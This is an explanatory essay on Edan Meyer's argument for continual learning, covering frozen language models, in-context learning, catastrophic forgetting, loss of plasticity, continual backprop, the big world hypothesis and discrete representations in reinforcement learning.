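# Edan Meyer's case for continual learning as the path to AGI

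## Edan Meyer and the objection to models that stop learning

Continual learning is learning that goes on for as long as a system is in use. People and animals learn this way, but most of today's AI systems do not. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, itself stops learning once the company that trained it releases it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and in particular about whether such a model could ever count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Edan Meyer, a PhD student at the University of Alberta who also makes YouTube videos about AI research, works on agents that never stop learning.

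Meyer came to Alberta from the University of Rochester and finished a master's degree in 2023 with Marlos C. Machado and Adam White. According to Machado's list of former students on the University of Alberta's *Note to Prospective Students*, Meyer then co-founded a company called Intract before starting a PhD with Rich Sutton. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Meyer had already thanked him in the acknowledgements of the master's thesis, *Characterizing Discrete Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for a new view of the field and for teaching Meyer "how to think big by first thinking small".

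Several of Meyer's YouTube videos explain other people's papers. *Learning Forever, Backprop Is Insufficient* covers experiments on neural networks that gradually lose the ability to learn, and a proposed remedy called continual backprop. *This AI Learns from YouTube* ends with a chapter of criticisms, and *Agent Learns to Do Reinforcement Learning* has a chapter on why Meyer likes the paper. These videos are good evidence of Meyer's interests but weaker evidence of Meyer's beliefs, since most of their claims come from the papers. The thesis is better evidence of those beliefs because Meyer is its only author and explains in it why an agent should keep learning at all.

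### How a language model learns, and when it stops

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which store what the model learns in training. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, which uses a huge, fixed body of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and much of what it needs to write programs or follow an argument.

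Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers, adjusting it towards answers that people prefer, and setting it tasks that a computer can mark, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes tests. This last kind of training has grown quickly. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says the laboratories are now betting that training on millions of checkable tasks, across thousands of practice environments, will produce general problem-solving skill. Optimists expect this approach to overcome the lack of continual learning along with other weaknesses.

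A model's weights stop changing on release, so everyone who uses that version uses the same frozen model. Manning's *Misconceptions, Limits, and Eminent Abilities of LLMs* lists the idea that LLMs continually improve themselves as a common mistake. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model learns in its weights while in use. When developers want a model to know something new, they go back to training and release another version. Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn* described this as retraining the model on everything it had already learned plus the new material. A reader objected that developers can continue pretraining from the existing weights. The reader is right, but the result is still a new frozen model, and the people using the old one have taught it nothing directly.

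One advantage of freezing a model is that the public gets the same model the company tested before release, and many methods of testing and controlling AI depend on this. Chan warned in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that many of those methods assume a single static model and are poorly suited to one that changes.

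A frozen model can still adapt within a conversation. Its input, called the context, holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents the user has supplied. If someone defines a made-up word in the first message, the model can use it correctly in the tenth. Researchers call this in-context learning. The weights don't change. The model computes each word of its reply from the context, which includes the definition, and it loses that definition when the context ends.

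Suppose an office assistant built on an LLM prepares sales reports for a company whose financial year starts in April. On Monday it labels January to March "first quarter". An employee corrects it, and it gets the quarters right for the rest of the session. When the employee opens a new session on Tuesday, the assistant makes the same mistake. The correction was in Monday's context but did not change the model's weights. Without it in Tuesday's context, the assistant followed the most common pattern in its training text.

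An obvious fix is to save a note about the financial year and insert it into every new context, as memory systems for LLMs do. This may be enough for a single fact, but skills are harder to pass on in notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, asks readers to imagine a series of students learning the saxophone. Each plays for one session, then writes notes for a successor who has never touched the instrument. Patel thinks that AIs confined to passing on notes cannot do whole jobs as well as people. The analogy is slightly unfair to LLMs, which start a task knowing far more than a student who has never held a saxophone. But it leads to the right question about any given job, which is how much of what a worker learns there could be passed on in writing.

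A context can also hold only so much, and a model does not always find the right item in it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds the more speculative worry that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas a change to the weights could form new ones. If that is correct, a longer context would not close the gap. This is still a conjecture about what happens inside the network. A frozen model's success at an unfamiliar task does not settle it, because outsiders can rarely tell whether the task needed a new concept or a new arrangement of old ones.

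### An agent that keeps updating

Reinforcement learning starts from a different picture. An agent, meaning a program that acts, receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward; then the cycle repeats. Nobody has to show it the right action. In the standard formulation, which Meyer uses, the agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

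Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Meyer's experiments use a γ of 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts more than a third as much as an immediate one.

The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities. One common way to improve a policy is to compare the return that followed an action with the return the agent expected from that situation. The algorithm then changes the network's weights to make the action more likely if the return was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

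The simplest continual agent makes a small change like this after every step for as long as it runs. An office assistant built this way would treat Monday's correction as a bad result and move its weights somewhat away from the January answer. On Tuesday it would start from the altered weights. The scheme is much harder to build than to describe, because one correction might not move the weights far enough, and moving them can damage other abilities.

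The agents in Meyer's thesis learn in batches rather than after each step. They gather 256 steps of experience, make ten passes over that batch to improve the policy, and then gather another 256. They count as continual learners because this cycle has no planned end. Reinforcement learning alone does not make a system a continual learner, since LLM developers also use it in the further training before release and then freeze the model.

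### Meyer's argument

Meyer's reasons for wanting an agent that never stops appear in the introduction and background chapter of the 2023 thesis. Set out as steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent in a complex environment such as the real world is vastly smaller than that world.
2. It therefore cannot model the world perfectly, or even a sizeable part of it. Meyer calls attempts to do so "futile".
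3. To an agent with an imperfect model, the world seems to be forever changing, even if the world itself follows fixed rules.
4. So to collect as much reward as it can, the agent has to keep adapting, and no single solution will serve it for good.

The third step is the least obvious, and a courier who can remember the map of only one district illustrates it. The city's streets never change, but the remembered map becomes useless whenever the courier enters another district. A courier who stopped learning after one map would do well in that district and badly everywhere else. A rough map of the whole city would never need replacing, but it would be less useful at any given moment than a detailed map of the current district. Overwriting the old map therefore makes the best use of a small memory. An agent can need continual learning either because the environment is really changing or because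 the agent is too small to hold all of it at once, and Meyer names both reasons.

The argument is good but easy to overextend, because its conclusion concerns only the best achievable reward. An agent that stops learning will fall short of that, but it may still do its job well. How far short it falls depends on how quickly its surroundings depart from what it learned. An assistant that relies on mathematics and English, which change little in a year, will lose less by not learning than one that has to keep up with a particular company's customers and unwritten rules.

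The argument also depends heavily on what "adapt" means. In the thesis it means changing the network, because the policy network receives only the current observation and has no other way to retain what it learns. A frozen LLM with a long context can retain information in that context. Someone could therefore accept every step of Meyer's argument and still reply that in-context learning, helped by saved notes, is all the adaptation an agent needs. Most of the dispute over frozen models is about whether that reply is right, and the thesis, which is about a different kind of agent, does not address it.

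Meyer's experiments illustrate the argument without really testing it. The agents had to find a goal in small grid worlds whose walls and objects moved to random new places, every 40,000 steps in one world and every 100,000 in the other. Meyer describes these changing worlds as a proxy for environments too big to model. After each change the agents took much longer to reach the goal because the old policy no longer fitted, and the two main types of agent then recovered before the next change. Because Meyer put the changes in by hand, the results don't show that a large, unchanging world would have the same effect. No agent in the comparison stopped learning, so the results also don't measure how much worse a frozen agent would have done.

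*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Meyer as third of five authors, makes the link to stopping explicit. It constructs a problem setting in which any agent that stops learning does worse than it could, whatever its size.

### What Meyer is on record as claiming

Discussions of continual learning tend to conflate three claims. The mildest is that frozen models lack something useful. The second is that AGI requires what they lack, and the most radical is that pretraining is the wrong place to start. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two, and each would need different evidence to support it.

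Meyer has clearly made a general version of the claim that frozen models lack something useful. The thesis is about reinforcement learning agents, so applying it to LLMs requires treating the office assistant as an agent that pursues a goal over a long period in a world its training text only partly covered. That description seems fair for an assistant that does the same job every day, but it is a stretch for a chatbot that someone asks one question about French grammar and never uses again.

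Meyer's view of AGI is less fully documented than his research. The argument in his thesis is about reward, and an agent can be generally intelligent without getting the highest possible reward, as every human is. Others have explicitly linked continual learning to AGI. Transformer reports that Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning in LLMs was a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck on the way to truly general intelligence, and that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed on Patel's podcast. Even that claim doesn't make continual learning a strict requirement for AGI, since a bottleneck might only slow progress.

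The thesis gives mixed evidence of Meyer's view on pretraining. Its first sentence places the work in a long quest for an agent that learns to achieve goals "without any prior knowledge or human intervention", and an LLM, which starts with a large share of everything people have written, is very far from that. But the sentence describes a motive, and Meyer doesn't argue there that prior knowledge does harm.

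If anything, the experiments point the other way. Before the agents in the changing worlds began to learn from reward, Meyer trained the part of the network that interprets images for 200,000 steps in one world and 500,000 in the other. An agent without this early training fell far behind the rest, but it also lacked the separate training signal for interpreting images and had to learn to do so from reward alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the early training. The early training was also much more limited than LLM pretraining, since it used images from the agent's own world and the image-reading part went on learning afterwards. Still, Meyer argues that a lifetime of faster adaptation easily makes up for the time spent on early learning. An advocate of pretrained models could say the same about pretraining, provided the model went on learning after release.

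## Forgetting and loss of plasticity in neural networks

Leaving the training algorithm running on a trained network, the obvious way to build an agent that never stops learning, causes two problems. The network loses abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After long enough, it also gets worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

### Why new learning overwrites old

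Networks forget because they use the same weights for many tasks, and each training step reduces the error on the current examples without accounting for earlier ones. Suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the inputs. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training sets both weights to 1. Its second task is to output 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Only w₁ affects that answer, so training raises w₁ to 3. The network now gets the second task right but outputs 4 on the first.

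Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, so the network had enough capacity for both. It forgot the first task because it then trained on the second alone. Training on both together would have found the shared solution. Replay applies this idea by mixing old data into the new.

Replay, which mixes earlier material into new training, works well against forgetting in small trials, but the model learns less new material. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six tasks one after another and ended with 19.3% of its original recall of the first. When half the training material for each new task came from earlier tasks, it kept 84.8% but learned only about half as much of the new material. Each old sentence is also replayed less often as more tasks are added. At the second task, there were 500 old sentences, each replayed about twelve times, while at the sixth there were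 2,500, each replayed about twice. A system that learned for years would have far more old material to replay.

A bad score on an old task can exaggerate how much a network has forgotten. In the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen points to studies in which a network's inner layers kept much of the old information and most of the damage was near the output. Retraining only the output layers restored performance on the old task fairly easily. This helps an engineer who still has the old data, but a deployed agent would keep giving wrong answers until someone noticed.

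### Why a network stops learning

Loss of plasticity means that earlier learning harms later learning. Psychologists saw signs of it in small networks around 2000. The best-known demonstration in modern networks is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), a *Nature* paper by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta. They found that three things tend to change inside a network as it loses plasticity.

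Some of the network's units stop working. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the most common kind outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's weights drift so far that the sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero. It then receives no training signal, so the weights leading into it stop changing. In one of the team's experiments, up to a quarter of the units stopped working this way over 800 tasks.

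The weights also grow. Large weights tend to make the error very sensitive to weight changes in some directions and hardly sensitive in others. Training steps small enough to be safe in the sensitive directions then make little progress in the rest, so learning slows.

Finally, the units come to duplicate one another. The team measured this with the effective rank of a layer:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

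Here pₖ is the share of the layer's outputs accounted for by the kth independent pattern, calculated as that pattern's singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. A layer with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for nearly everything, the effective rank falls towards 1 however many units the layer has, and the network has few distinct features to build on when it starts the next task.

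A new network has none of these problems, because it starts with small random weights. But the three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made plasticity worse even though all three measures were about the same as under ordinary training.

### Meyer's video and continual backprop

Meyer's video *Learning Forever, Backprop Is Insufficient* explains an early paper from this line of research, *Continual Backprop: Stochastic Gradient Descent with Persistent Randomness* (2021) by Dohare, Rupam Mahmood and Sutton. The video came out between August 2021, when the paper did, and April 2022, when a blog reposted the video's description. Backprop (backpropagation) is the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. In the description, Meyer attributes the claim that backprop is insufficient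 to the paper, then quotes its abstract. Neither the description nor the chapter list gives Meyer's own verdict.

The proposed remedy, continual backprop, keeps supplying the fresh randomness that a new network starts with. In the *Nature* version, each step begins with ordinary training: the network processes an example and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. The algorithm then updates a running score, called utility, for every unit in the hidden layers:

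u ← ηu + (1 − η) × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, the sum covers its outgoing weights, and η is 0.99. A unit has low utility if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. Suppose a unit has a utility of 1, an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose sizes add up to 0.4. Its contribution at this step is 0.2, so its new utility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992. One step of low output barely changes a unit's utility, but a unit whose output stayed at zero would lose more than 99% of its utility within 500 steps.

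The replacement rate, ρ, sets how quickly the algorithm replaces units. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the number of eligible units in a layer by ρ and adds the result to a counter. With 2,000 eligible units and a ρ of 0.0001, the counter grows by 0.2 per step, so the algorithm replaces one unit every five steps, always the eligible one with the lowest utility. Replacement was often slower in the experiments, with one 512-unit layer losing a unit only about every 200 updates.

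The new unit gets random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that adding it doesn't change what the network already computes. The zero weights also give it a utility of zero, which would make it the next unit to be replaced. The algorithm therefore protects each new unit from replacement until its age passes a maturity threshold, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 updates in the experiments. During that time, ordinary training can increase its outgoing weights if its output is useful.

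### The tests on images and a walking robot

Dohare and colleagues first turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. For each one, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks stay about equally hard, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning. In an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported that accuracy with ordinary training fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which can learn only very simple rules.

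A network trained with continual backprop maintained its accuracy over 5,000 tasks. It also reached its best accuracy on the last task in ten passes through the data, while a completely reset network needed about 125, so its earlier learning was helping.

The second image test started with five classes from the CIFAR-100 dataset and added five more at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on all the earlier classes. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes its relative accuracy began to fall, and it finished 5% less accurate. Continual backprop eliminated this gap.

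The robot was a simulated ant with eight joints, rewarded for moving forwards efficiently. It learned using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that LLM developers also use. Every 2 million steps the team changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. Standard PPO did well until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing every time. Most published experiments of this kind stop at about 3 million steps, which may be why the problem had attracted so little attention.

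Part of the collapse came from the standard settings of Adam, the method that turned error signals into weight changes, which sometimes produced very large updates. With better settings, PPO did much better on the changing floor, though it still declined after the first two changes. All the remedies used the better settings, so the fair comparison is with this tuned version of PPO, over which continual backprop has a smaller but still real advantage. The successful version of continual backprop also included a little L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Without it, results depended heavily on the exact settings.

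In the *Nature* abstract, the team claims that only methods that keep injecting diversity maintain plasticity indefinitely. This slightly overstates their own results, because L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet performance with it kept improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It did less well elsewhere, and in the ant robot experiment it kept the weights so small that the robot never settled on a good way of walking. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) later found that deep networks keep their plasticity if they are purely linear, so the loss of plasticity seems to come with the non-linear units that make deep learning useful.

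### Curing one problem can worsen the other

The CIFAR-100 test shows that preventing forgetting does not preserve plasticity. The network never stopped practising the old classes, and it still fell behind.

Preserving plasticity does not prevent forgetting either. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that continual backprop "does not tackle the forgetting problem". It scores each unit's utility on current data only, so it can replace a unit that matters for an old task. Jučas (2025) tested how much this matters in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*. The network learned to read handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. After the first 100 tasks, it trained on 2,400 more, and every hundredth one was the first task again. With continual backprop, the network forgot more than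 with ordinary training or any of three other methods, and it retained the first task no better even after 25 repetitions.

The test used a small network and was harsh because differently shuffled images have almost nothing in common. Jučas also found variants that caused less forgetting. One shrank a unit's weights and added noise instead of resetting them, which preserved performance on old tasks much better but reduced plasticity somewhat.

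Sutton is more optimistic. The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, though the published algorithm doesn't cure it. A score that reflected which units had been useful long ago might help, as the *Nature* paper suggests, but averaging over a longer period may not achieve this. When Jučas lowered η, which shortens the average, the network forgot the recurring task less.

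### How far this reaches large language models

The networks in these experiments were tiny next to an LLM, and Lampinen thinks this led the field to concentrate on the wrong problems. Researchers typically trained small models on many tasks and then tried to stop the tasks from interfering with each other. Tasks interfere less in larger models, partly because different tasks tend to change different weights in a wide network. Pretraining reduces forgetting further, especially in larger models. Lampinen's best evidence is that developers already train LLMs in stages, which would fail if each stage badly damaged what the model learned in the last.

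That argument is convincing for a few training stages planned by engineers, who can mix in old data and start again if something breaks, but less convincing for thousands of unplanned updates after release. The *Nature* team largely agrees about the planned stages. They expected continual backprop to bring little benefit when a pretrained model is tuned on only a few tasks, because the damage builds up over many tasks. Van de Ven, Wang and colleagues (2026), who want to combine weight updates with in-context learning and a separate memory, still describe forgetting as a persistent challenge for any method that puts new knowledge into the weights.

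In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured plasticity in language models directly by comparing two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After the same kind of further training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They traced this to the extra pretraining, which had made the model's weights more sensitive to any change.

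Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested the question over a much longer series of tasks. The first of them was also an author of the *Nature* paper. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and went round the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle on, while larger ones improved for a while before they turned. The turning point followed a power law:

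T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights, excluding the table that converts tokens into numbers. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly consistent with what Springer and colleagues found.

The paper concludes that scale alone cannot prevent the loss. That is a fair reading of its formula, but the formula also suggests that the problem may be remote for very large models. For a model with 100 billion weights, more than 300 times the largest one tested, it puts the turning point at about 81 trillion tokens. An office producing a million tokens a day would need over 200,000 years to supply them. Nobody knows whether the formula holds that far, or whether a narrow, repetitive stream of office work would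 do damage sooner than a rotation of whole languages. The effects were also small. The largest model had improved by only about 1.5% before reaching its turning point.

More important for the theory, plasticity also declined when the team mixed all eight languages from the start, although they tried this only on their three smallest models. Abrupt changes of task are therefore not the whole cause, as some researchers had suspected. The usual explanations based on activity inside the network didn't account for the decline either. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but the model that lost the most plasticity showed no such build-up of inactive units in its later cycles. This weakens the case for continual backprop, which works by recycling idle units. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list it as a possible remedy but did not test it.

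Weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, is an easier remedy that already has some support. Developers routinely use it, usually at a setting of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights at various settings, then trained them further on twelve tasks. Stronger decay generally made the models learn the new tasks better. For reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 after a normal amount of pretraining and 0.3 after a long one. Sometimes the model that scored worse after pretraining did better after the further training. Some of the loss of plasticity in current models may therefore come from developers tuning them for the pretraining score alone. But each model had only one further round of training on a task, so the results do not show that weight decay would preserve plasticity in a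 model that kept training indefinitely.

Chan's 2026 talk instead addresses forgetting, with new results on the idea that in-context learning makes changes to the weights less destructive. A model that can work out from its context which task it is doing can, in principle, make a more targeted update. If the office assistant can see from its documents that it is working for the company whose year starts in April, learning from the correction need not change how it labels quarters for everyone else. Chan's title claims only that in-context learning "can mitigate" forgetting, not that it prevents it. If this holds up, a pretrained model's abilities would help a continual learner.

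Kang (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, goes further and proposes learning the whole series of tasks in context, without changing the weights. The tasks can still interfere with one another, however. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes this interference mathematically. A longer context averages out the noise within each task, but the other tasks still pull the answer away from the right one, however long the context gets. The order of the tasks also matters, and later tasks that resemble an earlier one harm it the most.

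Even a network that neither forgot nor lost plasticity might learn poorly. Lampinen suggests that the real problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. LLMs have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as that should allow. A researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* made the same complaint in 2022, that few people were measuring how past learning speeds up future learning. Dohare and colleagues also regard plasticity as only the first step towards cumulative learning.

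Lampinen also cautions that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal in AI. Even if a mathematician learns a new area more efficiently than a language model does, the model may still discover something in it.

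## What a continually learning agent needs

Researchers at Alberta have a general answer to Lampinen's doubt. They argue that the world is too large for an agent to learn it once and then stop learning, and they call this the big world hypothesis.

### Why a small agent should keep moving

Khurram Javed, then a PhD student at the university, set out the hypothesis in a talk in March 2023. According to the summary in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), the world in many problems is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Sutton argues in Sequoia Capital's interview that the world must be far more complex than any one agent because it contains many others.

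A small calculation illustrates the courier's reason for overwriting old maps. Suppose an agent can store only one number and must predict a quantity that is always 0 in one half of the world and 10 in the other. The best fixed guess is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. Another agent moves its number a tenth of the way towards each value it sees. If it spends 100 steps at a time in each half, its squared error jumps to about 100 whenever it crosses over, but soon falls, and averages about 5. If it crosses over every ten steps, its squared error averages about 25, which is no better than the fixed guess.

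An agent that could store two numbers and tell which half it was in would make no errors and could stop learning. So the argument depends on the agent remaining too small however much its designers enlarge it. That is a strong assumption, given that a large language model has billions of weights.

Sutton and Javed think the world is too complex for any agent to model fully. When their interviewers suggested that AI companies could generate unlimited artificial training data, Sutton called it "a big mistake", because a little program can only generate a little world. Javed said that for a drone that navigates by echolocation, experts would have to work out what the right data looked like before anyone could generate it. An interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulators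 against the real world, and that the agent should do this for itself. But he thereby concedes that training in simulation works wherever somebody will pay for the engineers.

### An agent inside its own world

Researchers who wanted to study a small agent in a big world usually made the agent small by capping its memory, network or energy use. *The World Is Bigger!*, which Meyer co-wrote with Lewandowski and colleagues for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, argues that such caps are arbitrary and penalise scaling up, a major source of progress in machine learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual test environments change in unnatural ways and don't really put a small agent in a big world. The abrupt changes in Meyer's own grid worlds are open to the same criticism.

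The 2025 paper models the agent as a program running inside its environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Every cell follows the same simple rule, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its neighbours. People have built working computers out of patterns in this grid, so it can run any program. An agent there would be a finite patch of cells. Some would hold its observations, some its actions, and the rest its memory, including the weights of any neural network. The patch could grow without limit, but it would always be too small to hold a copy of the whole grid.

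Lewandowski and colleagues then define interactivity, a measure of how far an agent keeps adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here, the future is the agent's observations and actions over a set number of coming steps, and the past is all its observations and actions so far. K(future) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the future, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past.

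A high score requires behaviour that is complex but can be predicted from the agent's past. An agent that repeats one action forever in an unchanging setting scores almost nothing, because a very short program can print its future. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores almost nothing, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the long program needed to print its future. The team proves that an agent's capacity limits the highest score it can reach, and that this limit rises with capacity.

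The score may not measure an ability to keep adapting. The team calls the claim that it does a thesis, and describes it as speculative and philosophical. They are right to be careful, because a music box would score well without learning anything. If its cylinder holds a thousand random notes, printing the tune from nothing takes a long program, but printing it takes only a short one if the program can refer to an earlier playing.

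In the part of the proof that covers agents in general, an agent has stopped learning only when its whole internal state stops changing. By this definition, a music box that is still turning hasn't stopped learning, and neither has a frozen LLM that is still adding to its context. So that part of the theorem gives no reason to prefer changing the weights over learning in context.

### An agent that seeks out things to learn

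No program can compute K in general, so the team's algorithm uses prediction error instead. Alongside its policy, the agent has a predictor, which estimates what the agent will observe and do later on. At every step:

1. The policy imagines its next ten actions.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor tries to predict them, and the algorithm adds up its squared errors.
3. A second copy does the same, but learns from each imagined action as it goes.
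4. The algorithm adjusts the policy to widen the gap between the two totals.
5. The agent takes one real action, and the real predictor learns from it.

If the frozen copy's errors total 12 and the learning copy's total 5, the estimated interactivity is 7. The policy therefore steers towards behaviour that the agent cannot yet predict but could quickly learn to.

An agent that stops learning must get a low score. Once the predictor stops, the two copies are identical and the gap is zero. If only the policy stops, its behaviour settles into a fixed pattern that the predictor can eventually master, leaving nothing more to learn. The result is sound but nearly true by definition, since the score measures how much learning helps.

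The agent in the experiment had no outside world and observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a deep network that was either purely linear or used ordinary non-linear units (ReLUs).

The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear policy maintained its interactivity by producing actions that traced a constantly changing wave. A fixed linear rule can predict a short stretch of such a wave but not all of it, so the predictor always had more to learn. Making the linear network wider raised its interactivity slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot.

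The benefit of depth is surprising, because a stack of linear layers can't compute anything that a single linear layer can't. According to the team, extra layers help because they let the network change its overall function faster. In this test, then, more capacity helped the agent adapt faster without widening the range of functions it could represent.

The difference between the two networks fits the earlier evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity, but it may have other causes. To adjust the policy, the algorithm traces the effect of each weight through ten imagined steps of a network up to four layers deep, which makes up to forty layers in total. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable and could explain part of the difference. A linear predictor may also have suited a linear policy.

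A test like this is useful for comparing how well learning algorithms keep learning, and nobody has to design a long series of tasks for it. It is much less informative about AGI. A linear network won, although it could never learn to report whether exactly one of two switches is on, and the losing network used the kind of non-linear units on which most modern AI depends. The test includes no task that anybody wants done and no comparison with a frozen model that has a long context. The team speculates that an agent able to sustain some level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including whatever earns the most reward. That would connect the test to ordinary goals, but the linear network's success makes so general a claim hard to believe.

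### An encoding that adapts faster

An agent that has to keep relearning needs to do so quickly. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) asked whether an agent's speed of relearning depends on how it encodes what it sees. The paper appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2024 and covers the same three problem settings as Meyer's master's thesis.

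Suppose an agent sums up each image in four variables, each with eight possible values, and the current values are 3, 1, 8 and 5. It could pass these on as four plain numbers. Or it could write each variable as a row of eight digits, with a 1 in the position of the value and zeros everywhere else:

00100000 10000000 00000001 00001000

This one-hot encoding turns the four variables into 32 numbers, of which four are 1 and the rest are 0. It carries the same information as the plain numbers, but gives each value its own weight in the first layer. With plain numbers, the same weight multiplies a variable whatever its value, so a change that improves the response to a 3 also alters the response to an 8.

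The agents learned their encodings with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a code and try to rebuild the image from it. Meyer and colleagues compared a dense code of ordinary decimal numbers, a sparse code in which most numbers were zero but the rest could be decimals, and a one-hot code. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the one-hot code had 36 variables with 256 values each, for a total of 9,216 numbers. An end-to-end baseline learned without an autoencoder.

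The environments were three small mazes, which the agent saw as images. The first was an empty room, the second had a wall to get past, and in the third the agent had to pick up a key and open a door. They had 64, 172 and 292 possible states. In the two harder mazes, one action in ten was randomly replaced with a different one.

In the world-model experiments, networks trained on a million recorded moves to predict the result of each action. The team then ran each model forward for 30 steps and compared the agent's predicted positions with its actual ones. In the empty room, the dense and one-hot models were both nearly perfect. In the harder mazes, the one-hot model was clearly more accurate, especially on rare events. The dense and sparse models seldom predicted that the agent would pass through the gap in the wall, and they had trouble with the key and the door, which an agent moving at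 random rarely reaches.

But when the team made the world models large enough, all the encodings did equally well. One-hot encoding helped only when the model was too small for its maze, which is the situation the big world hypothesis describes. In a world of 292 states, a designer could get the same benefit by using a larger network. The two sides disagree about whether that option runs out in the real world, and a maze this small can't settle the question.

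The team next trained agents to reach the goal in a maze that never changed. When the autoencoders and policies both trained from the start, the one-hot agent was the slowest of those with autoencoders, because its autoencoder took longest to train. When the team instead trained all the autoencoders to about the same quality before the agents began learning from reward, the one-hot and sparse agents needed only a third to a half as many policy updates as the dense one.

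The differences were largest when the layout kept changing. These are the average rewards per layout over 30 runs, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Encoding | Wall maze | Key-and-door maze |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Dense | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Sparse | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| One-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

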